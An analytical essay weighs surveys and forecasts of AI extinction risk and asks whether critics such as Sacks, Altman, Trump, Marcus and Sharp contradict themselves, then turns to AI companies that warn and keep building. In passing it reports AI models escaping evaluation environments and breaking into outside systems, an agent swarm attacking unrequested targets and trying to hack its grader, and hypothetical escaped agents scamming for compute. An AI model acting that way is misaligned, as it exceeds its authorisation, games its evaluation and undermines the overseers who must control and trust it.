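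Field found two clusters of belief among experts. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and tends to think the risks are overstated. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety theory, and 63% of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field concludes that better explanation would help. It may, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their concern could have come before their knowledge.

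A much larger survey can be read as showing that researchers aren't worried about extinction. A team at University College London questioned 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" It published its reading of the answers as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK), and concluded that the survey "suggests not". The full paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), contrasts the respondents with the few powerful voices that dominate public debate.

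Answers to the open-ended question are good evidence of which problems researchers think of first, but poor evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. The survey therefore supports critics who say that extinction gets too large a share of the attention, but it doesn't show whether the warnings overstate the risk.

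### How the wording moves the answer

The most widely quoted figure, a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people, or 15% of those contacted, responded. To see how much the wording mattered, the researchers asked each participant one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

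| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The second row should not be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The group's answers are inconsistent, although no individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

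Rounding makes the gap look bigger than it is. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. Across the three versions, between 41.2% and 51.4% of participants gave an answer of at least 10%. If few people choose a number in between, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes one half. A fairly small change in opinion can therefore double the median, while the mean moves by only about three points.

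In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critic objected to the framing of the extinction questions. The survey allows a partial check on this objection. Grace and colleagues also asked 2,704 participants to assume that machines will one day reach human level at all tasks, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean fell to 9%. So the typical answer doesn't depend on asking only about disaster, though some of the very high answers may.

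Ezra Karger and colleagues found a more worrying result in a related study of college graduates, which Grace and her co-authors cite as an extreme example. When participants first saw the odds of some very unlikely events, their estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of almost a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and probably less easily swayed, but no one can use an estimate that depends this heavily on context to decide whether the right figure is 5% or 0.5%.

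The same survey also suggests that many researchers are concerned about AI risk but think the public alarm is largely misinformed. About 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, while 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Different random subsets answered these questions, but if both shares hold for the whole sample, at least a quarter of the researchers accepted both claims. Nearly half of the participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones also gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

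Opinion on how fast AI should progress may have shifted since 2023, when about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future and 38% said faster. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so one can't read the change as an exact trend.

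### Superforecasters and AI experts

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought experts together with "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate on short-range questions, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, so each side had good reason to listen to the other. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results.

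The AI experts and superforecasters still ended far apart. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. These medians come from 29 experts and 88 superforecasters, and individual answers varied far more. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of participants gave answers from about one in a million to 37%.

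The tournament also included the question about 10% of humanity dying within five years, which allows a comparison with the 2026 panel.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

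In 2022, both groups thought a catastrophe on this scale was several times as likely as extinction. So someone who fears that AI will kill a great many people but doubts that it will kill everyone is in line with the typical forecaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute later had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work together to find out why. In the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a gap of more than 160-fold. Apart from extinction, the definition covered only a collapse in which the world economy or population stayed tiny for at least a million years, so a comfortable life under the rule of machines would not have counted. When the question was instead whether more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period, the medians were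 32% and 1%. That gap is much smaller, at 32-fold, which suggests that the two sides differ partly over whether humanity would recover.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate across all subjects. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave a 21.4% probability to the score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems, while superforecasters gave it 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY, a test of reading long texts.

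Superforecasters have since changed their outlook on the pace of AI. In a LEAP round in spring 2026, superforecasters and experts predicted when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

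People who fear AI have also predicted its progress reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, above 10%. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate.

These results are evidence against the view that the worried group simply overrates the technology. They also make the superforecasters' low extinction figures somewhat less credible, since the superforecasters presumably based them partly on an expectation of slower progress. But a forecaster who correctly predicts how capable AI will become can still be wrong about whether it will turn on people, and exam scores provide little evidence about that.

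### Well-known personal estimates

Newspapers quote individuals more often than they quote panels. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom) and that the events it covers vary, so the last column of this table matters as much as the middle one.

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
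| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity (as he put it in March 2024) |
| Neel Nanda, researcher at Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer and critic of the warnings | About 0% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI |
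| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Almost 100% | p(doom), event not specified |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | About 50% | p(doom), event not specified |
| Lina Khan, former US regulator | 15% | p(doom), event not specified |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

Nanda's figure comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which quotes him calling the risk "ridiculously high". The figures for Yampolskiy and LeCun are from Field. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the figures for Yudkowsky and Christiano, which come from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI.

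That list also puts Hinton's estimate at about 50%, more than double the top of the range that Axios reports. A critic and a supporter could therefore both quote Hinton accurately and still disagree about what he thinks. People tend to quote these figures without saying what period they cover, though Evan Hubinger's, reported by Common Dreams, covers the next decade.

Comparing Amodei's 25% with the 5% from the AI Impacts survey would be unfair, because his figure is for things going "really, really badly", which could happen in many ways that leave most people alive and in charge. Someone who thinks 25% is too high would need to say which outcomes count as going that badly before any survey could help.

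### Who answers, and what nobody can check

The people who answer such surveys are not a random sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given. The wording was slightly different and two years had passed, but according to the paper, the gap probably also reflects who chose to attend.

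Expert samples can have the same problem in a milder form. In the persuasion tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid such a bias by describing their survey vaguely in the invitations and paying people to take part. They found no large bias where they checked, but they can't rule one out because 85% of the people they contacted didn't respond.

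Averaging doesn't remove these difficulties. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a search for one reliable combined forecast of existential risk. The search found several, which differed by more than a factor of ten. In one case, forecasters had rated an outcome as more likely than a broader outcome that included it.

As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, track records aren't enough to decide whom to trust about an event as rare as extinction. Superforecasters qualify by accurately forecasting questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody can check whether that skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

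### Which warnings look exaggerated

Subject to those limits, the typical estimate in every group supports a critic who says that a 25% chance of extinction this century is too high. The typical estimate was 3% among the AI experts in the tournament and 0.38% among the superforecasters. It was 5% among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, but for a broader event over a longer period. The critic can't call 25% a fringe view, though, because when Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 25%.

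A critic who means that the danger is practically zero gets no such support. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 31 million expected deaths among people now alive. That risk would not justify every precaution. The hypothetical policy in the previous section, which saves lives from AI but causes 20 million deaths by delaying medicines, saves more lives than it loses only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The typical superforecaster would therefore reject it, and the typical AI expert in the tournament would narrowly accept it. But both have a reason to look for less harmful precautions.

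The forecasts also fit the wording of the 2023 statement, which set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of all global catastrophic risk this century that each LEAP expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 67% if AI progresses rapidly and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Either share puts AI among the main dangers, so a critic who thinks it an exaggeration even to list AI with them disagrees with the typical expert on the panel.

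Critics who think the warnings predict superintelligence too soon have some expert support. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders did when they warned that superintelligence was imminent. But the experts in the persuasion tournament underestimated AI's scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so critics who rely on expert opinion to call the warnings premature should allow for the chance that experts are underestimating AI progress again.

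## Public figures who grant the danger and attack the warnings

To tell whether a critic has contradicted himself, one has to look at his own words, because surveys can only show whether he disagrees with most specialists. David Sacks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, President Trump, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the writer Andrew Sharp have all attacked warnings about AI. They differ a good deal in how much danger they grant and which warnings they attack, so a judgment about one doesn't apply to the others.

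### What Sacks has granted

In 2024, before he joined the Trump administration, Sacks called AI "a wonderful tool for the betterment of humanity" but described artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most mental work) as "a potential successor species". He also said he found it unsettling that OpenAI's declared mission was to create AGI. A successor species replaces the one before it, so he was warning of human extinction or at least lasting displacement. He gave no probability, and "potential" could mean a chance of one in three or one in a thousand.

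On the June 2025 podcast, Sacks said only that the risk was "nonzero" and well below 30%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Sacks could consistently call that estimate exaggerated if his own figure for the same decade were 2%, but not if it were 20%, and he declined to give one.

Sacks complained on the podcast that the evidence did not justify so much alarm. That is compatible with some risk, but his own 2024 remark would fail the same standard, because nobody had observed a machine replacing a species. He had reasoned his way to that possibility, much as the people he criticises did, so he can't fairly dismiss their reasoning for lack of observations while keeping his own.

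### Whether the podcast hosts meant jobs

Zvi Mowshowitz accused the hosts of contradicting themselves, but he also suspected that they sometimes used "existential risk" to mean the effect on jobs, which would partly clear them. The conversation gives this reading some support. While discussing unemployment and growth, the hosts remarked that the Biden administration's export rules for AI chips would not solve existential risk. They also called it a "doomer story" when a company blamed layoffs on AI. Mowshowitz worked from a transcript that mostly did not identify the speakers, so he attributed the confusion to the group.

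If a host used "existential risk" to mean a threat to jobs, he never granted that AI might end humanity, so the charge of contradiction fails. He would still have misled his audience, because the term has a settled meaning in debates about AI and most people who follow them would have understood it that way.

This reading does not fit Sacks, who spoke of a superintelligence beyond human control and a "successor species", not of unemployment. But he has also treated warnings about jobs and warnings about extinction as one subject. When Barack Obama shared an article about AI and job losses, Sacks wrote on X that this was part of an influence operation and warned of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", though he said in the same post that it was fine to be concerned about such a transformational technology. Plenty of people expect mass unemployment without expecting AI to kill anyone.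 If listeners think that those who warn about jobs and those who warn about extinction belong to one campaign, a poor forecast about jobs will make them doubt a warning about extinction that other people made on other grounds.

### His reasons for a low estimate

Two months after the podcast, Sacks gave some reasons to think the worst scenarios unlikely. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as expecting many specialised AI applications instead of one superintelligence that captures all the value. He also saw a clear division of labour between people and machines. He said models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that they did not choose their own goals, and that people had to supply context, prompt them heavily and check their output. Fortune (2025) lists another of his reasons, the spread of open-source models, which works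 against monopoly.

These arguments at least gave Sacks a case for a low probability, whereas calling it "nonzero" had told listeners almost nothing. Some of the arguments are better than others. Competition does make it less likely that one company or system will dominate everyone else, but it doesn't protect against misuse, and models that anyone can download make misuse easier.

The argument about goals fails because instrumental convergence applies equally to goals that people set. A system could therefore resist correction without forming a goal of its own.

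Sacks's picture of models that need constant prompting and checking is also out of date. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which their models got outside the test environment. People had set these tests, so Sacks could still say that the models had not chosen their own objectives, but they went beyond where their developers wanted them.

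### Questioning the messenger

In October 2025 Sacks attacked Anthropic's motives, writing on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). He also held it mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. In June 2026 he argued that one can question a messenger's record and still take the risk seriously. That is correct for accusations about motive, so this attack is consistent with taking the risk seriously, whether or not he was right about Anthropic's motives.

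The defence covers only part of what Sacks had said, however. He has accused others of scaremongering about AI, which leaves open whether the danger is real. But he has also said that there is very little evidence of the danger, and he can't defend that claim by saying that he was only talking about the people who warn of it.

Sacks's view of the people giving the warnings has also shifted. On the podcast, he disagreed with Chamath Palihapitiya and said he thought Anthropic's people had believed in the risk all along. Four months later, he was describing their warnings as a strategy. He could hold both opinions, since sincere people can use fear deliberately, but most people who hear "fear-mongering" will assume that those accused of it don't believe their own warnings. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was suggesting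 that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated".

### "Panic" and his own rule for acting

In an interview from the first half of 2026, Sacks told the presenter Larry Kudlow that there was "almost like a moral panic" around AI. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* also quotes his comparison with climate change, which he described as another imminent catastrophe that supposedly demanded government intervention, with "very little evidence to support it". The comparison only helps him with listeners who already doubt the case for climate policy, because scientists have a great deal of evidence for global warming.

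In the same interview he admitted that some of the most advanced models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, and he put Anthropic's Mythos model "at the level of a cyber weapon". He also said that "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it", though not in a knee-jerk way. A fair test of his position has to use that standard for action, not his opponents'.

Most people would consider a commercially developed cyberweapon a problem, so under the rule, AI hacking needed some response. Sacks did not want that response to be licensing. In August he complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and register cars, which are known for slow bureaucracy. In September, in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he left safety to the companies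 and said, "I think this is becoming a panic". But he welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports him declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

So he did support doing something, though his rule doesn't specify how much. Anyone who finds voluntary commitments feeble disagrees with him about the downsides of stricter rules. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, responds to that disagreement by pointing out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

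Waiting for evidence of an actual problem, as Sacks's rule requires of the government, is riskier with extinction than with hacking. Hackers usually do limited damage before they do enormous damage, so a government can wait and still have time to respond. With a permanent loss of control, the first conclusive evidence might be the event itself. Sacks could reasonably reply that smaller failures would come first and give people time, and smaller failures did come. But then he ought to treat them as the warnings his rule depends on. He came closest to breaking that rule when he spoke of a panic only days after Anthropic had disclosed another incident.

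Calling AI fears a "panic" criticizes how people are reacting without denying the danger, since people can panic in a real fire. Grice's test here is whether Sacks would accept adding "but even the true risk calls for strict rules". He plainly wouldn't, so listeners who conclude that he opposes strict rules have understood him. They are more likely to misjudge how great he thinks the danger is. Someone who heard only that AI fears were becoming a panic would hardly guess that Sacks had called AGI a potential successor species, or had said he thought all the time about losing control of superintelligence.

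### Altman and the launch of Mythos

Altman's early statements were more alarming than anything Sacks has said. In *Machine Intelligence, Part 1*, a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill every human. He was therefore ranking AI largely by how bad the outcome would be, and could have thought the probability quite low. At a conference later that year, he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this means a probability above 50%, but he seems to have been at least half joking.

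In May 2023 Altman signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Two weeks earlier he had testified before a Senate subcommittee, where Senator Richard Blumenthal read the 2015 sentence back to him and suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. He spoke of the industry causing significant harm to the world only after Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that he had still not told the senators his worst fear. If a senator could read "the continued existence of humanity" as a remark about employment with its author in front of him, Mowshowitz's suspicion about the podcast hosts is not far-fetched.

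On the *Core Memory* podcast in April 2026, Altman called Anthropic's launch of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had presented the model as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had limited access to it for that reason. Altman granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

Altman's mockery of Anthropic for frightening people is consistent with his earlier statement that AI threatened humanity's existence, because the Mythos launch was about hacking. One can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and also that a company is overselling a particular model's skill at breaking into computers. Altman was also criticising how Anthropic sold the model, and companies can use a real danger to sell things. He granted that some concerns were real, which kept his criticism from suggesting that the danger was invented. Anyone who repeats his phrase without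 that concession brings back the misleading suggestion.

The podcast remark was a rival's verdict on Anthropic's advertising, so it was never good evidence about the danger either way. If he had meant that the fear of AI hacking was baseless, later events would count heavily against him. Sacks, who is no friend of Anthropic, compared Mythos to a weapon. Basu mentions that OpenAI's own models went on to hack outside systems, and that in September Altman said OpenAI would put off its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

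Altman's position on regulation has changed. In 2015 he wanted governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, and in 2023 he proposed to the Senate that an agency license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing AI would be disastrous. People can change their minds in two years without contradicting themselves, but his estimate of the danger, his view of the drawbacks of regulation, or his view of the competition with China must have changed. A critic could test his consistency better by asking him which it was than by quoting the remark about marketing.

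### Trump and the White House Accord

On 10 September 2026, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was worried about losing to China, and said the United States led by about a year but would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win. That same week, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 10%.

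Nineteen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It sounds as if a president with no fears about AI had reversed himself and agreed to a treaty on superintelligence.

The Accord's name is the first reason to doubt it. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, caution that the term in the Accord refers broadly to AI, not to systems that far exceed the best human minds. The document itself has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

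The fullest account of its contents is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
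2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

None of these provisions mentions extinction or loss of control. webindia123's report uses the phrase "losing control", but in describing a warning that technology executives had given before the meeting. The closest commitment is the promise about alignment and unintended hacking. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer during a test has escaped its developer's control in a small way, and Mascellino connects the wording to the recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Accord therefore addresses minor failures of control without mentioning a catastrophic one.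 None of its four layers requires a company to slow down or stop training.

The signatories did use one strong phrase, calling the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". In doing so they conceded that AI could make the future unsafe. But stolen medical records and home-made chemical weapons would be reason enough to write that, and Trump did not reverse himself, since he could have agreed with every line while believing that the chance of extinction was zero.

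The Accord did not change Trump's approach to regulation either. It creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the Accord to mean that the country would stick to self-regulation. The text does leave room for later laws. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing AI open.

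Trump is consistent, but mainly because he grants so little of the danger. Like Andrew Ng, he rejects the first premise of the charge of inconsistency. He may still be wrong, because having no concern at all about extinction is the position the forecasts support least.

The president has no concerns about extinction and his AI adviser thinks the risk is above zero, but a difference of opinion between two men doesn't make the administration inconsistent, and a government can act on either view. Such differences also help explain how so many people could sign or welcome the Accord. Basu says that Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Someone who puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%, as Amodei has, could hardly think voluntary audits sufficient, though someone who puts it near zero might think them more than enough.

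### Marcus and Sharp

Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* in September 2026, when extinction warnings were getting heavy news coverage. The title, addressed to a CNN presenter, denies only that AI will kill everyone within about four years. A person could agree with it and still expect AI to kill a billion people by 2030, or everyone by 2060.

It also contradicts a stronger claim than some of the people giving warnings had made. In his resignation post, which Constantin quotes, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Someone can believe that and still think it probably won't happen. Anyone who gives extinction by 2030 a 5% chance would agree that AI is not going to kill all humans by then, in the ordinary sense in which people say it isn't going to rain.

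Marcus has long doubted the extinction forecasts while demanding regulation. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the Senate hearing two months later he proposed a safety review for new AI systems, like the one medicines undergo. So a person who rejects the extinction forecasts may still want much stricter rules than Sacks or Trump does. Rejecting the forecasts usually gives the misleading impression that nothing need be done, but Marcus's position doesn't give that impression to people who know his record.

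In *Some of All Fears*, published on 18 September, Sharp (2026) calls anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of public conversation absurd and irresponsible. He is sure that some form of self-improving AI will exist soon, if it doesn't already. He can also imagine a more distant future in which AI agents escape, roam the internet and scam people for money to pay for their computing. But he doubts that such agents will ever have malicious aims of their own, or that people would be helpless against them.

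That is a perfectly coherent view. It accepts a partial loss of control and denies that extinction would follow, and Sharp supports the denial by going through some of the ways in which it might:

- Biological weapons that kill billions would be very hard to make in practice.
- Launching nuclear weapons takes several people, and even Russia's automatic retaliation system reportedly needs a human to activate it.
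- Most large companies and banks keep backups disconnected from any network, so an attack could not wipe out everyone's records.

These arguments are better than a general appeal to common sense, and they should lower a reader's estimate of the risk from each of those routes, though not to zero. The safety of a procedure that relies on several people depends on how hard they are to deceive, and a very capable system might find a route that isn't on the list. The bank records have little to do with extinction.

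Sharp also thinks people who fear extinction assume that humans will be "completely powerless" to intervene. That may be true of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is close to 100%, but it can't be true of Hubinger or Hinton. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance gives survival a 90% chance, and presumably expects human intervention to help bring that about.

The essay is weakest when it discusses the people giving the warnings. Sharp says that some of them "are just crazy" and wants the public to regard AI developers as fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong. He cites two warnings as evidence. In 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, a primitive language model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release, and in 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. A record of false alarms is a fair reason to trust someone less,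 but Amodei gave his jobs forecast one to five years, so it has not yet failed. And most of the surveyed experts don't run AI companies. Their estimate of the extinction risk, a few per cent, would be the same without Anthropic's warnings.

Sharp comes close to contradicting himself on one point, though not the one the charge is about. He calls AI leaders' fears "vague and unfalsifiable", meaning that nothing could prove them wrong. Yet he treats their earlier fears as having turned out wrong, and he had just quoted a specific warning from Amodei, who worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The word "could" makes the warning hard to test, but by September 2027 people should have a fair idea of whether it was reasonable. Because the warning was about a very expensive cyberattack,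 its failure would not settle much about extinction.

### Sorting the cases

| Speaker | What he grants | What he attacks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, on Anthropic's motives | A nonzero risk of losing control of superintelligence | The company's honesty and aims | Consistent |
| Sacks, on hype and panic | The same risk, with no figure | The level of alarm and the evidence for it | Misleading |
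| Other All-In hosts | "Existential risk", perhaps meaning jobs | People who warn about AI | Misleading if they meant jobs |
| Altman | A threat to humanity's existence, and some concerns about Mythos | The way Anthropic marketed Mythos | Consistent |
| Trump | No concern about extinction | Extinction fears | Consistent |
| Marcus | Dangers that justify regulation | A forecast that everyone will die by 2030 | Consistent |
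| Sharp | Escaped AI agents, and reasonable anxiety | Talk of extinction | Consistent |

None of these figures has flatly contradicted himself about extinction, which would require saying both that the risk is serious and that it is practically zero. Sacks would contradict himself if he stood by his earlier remarks and also said, as Trump did, that he had no concerns about extinction at all.

The verdict on Sacks is the most open to dispute. A defender could say that "nonzero" was an honest answer from someone who doesn't know the number, and that nobody has to repeat every qualification in every interview. That defense would excuse a private citizen more easily than the president's adviser on AI, whose listeners want to know whether the government should act. Sacks could clear the matter up by giving a rough figure. If he said one in a million, his opposition to binding rules would be easy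 to understand, but he would have to explain why he thinks about such a remote danger all the time. If he said 5%, he would be more worried than the typical AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and it would be strange for him to accuse people who say 10% of panic.

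## Companies that warn of extinction and keep building

Critics who think AI companies are bluffing about extinction usually argue that an executive who really believed his product might kill everyone would stop making it. In September 2026 one researcher at Anthropic quit over this fear, and several others who publicly said they shared it kept their jobs.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his post at length. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He expected superhuman systems that could soon hack anything and acquire real power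 and resources.

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an employee resigned from Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Resigning therefore cost him money, and he no longer gained anything by talking up the company's value.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon backed him. He wrote that the company's staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance of that within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but, as Axios reports, still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

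Other researchers agreed. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that the more senior AI developers are, the more concerned they tend to be. Paul Christiano said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. But a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction.

Coxon left, Hubinger stayed, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that same week. All three say the danger is serious, so either the belief alone doesn't determine what a person will do, or some of them are insincere. A critic who suspects Hubinger or Christiano of insincerity needs evidence beyond their work with AI companies, because the dispute is over whether a sincere person could do that work.

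### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that two developments had changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

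The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

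1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
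3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is keeping to it.

He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Although he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, he was asking for more time, and his company would keep building models.

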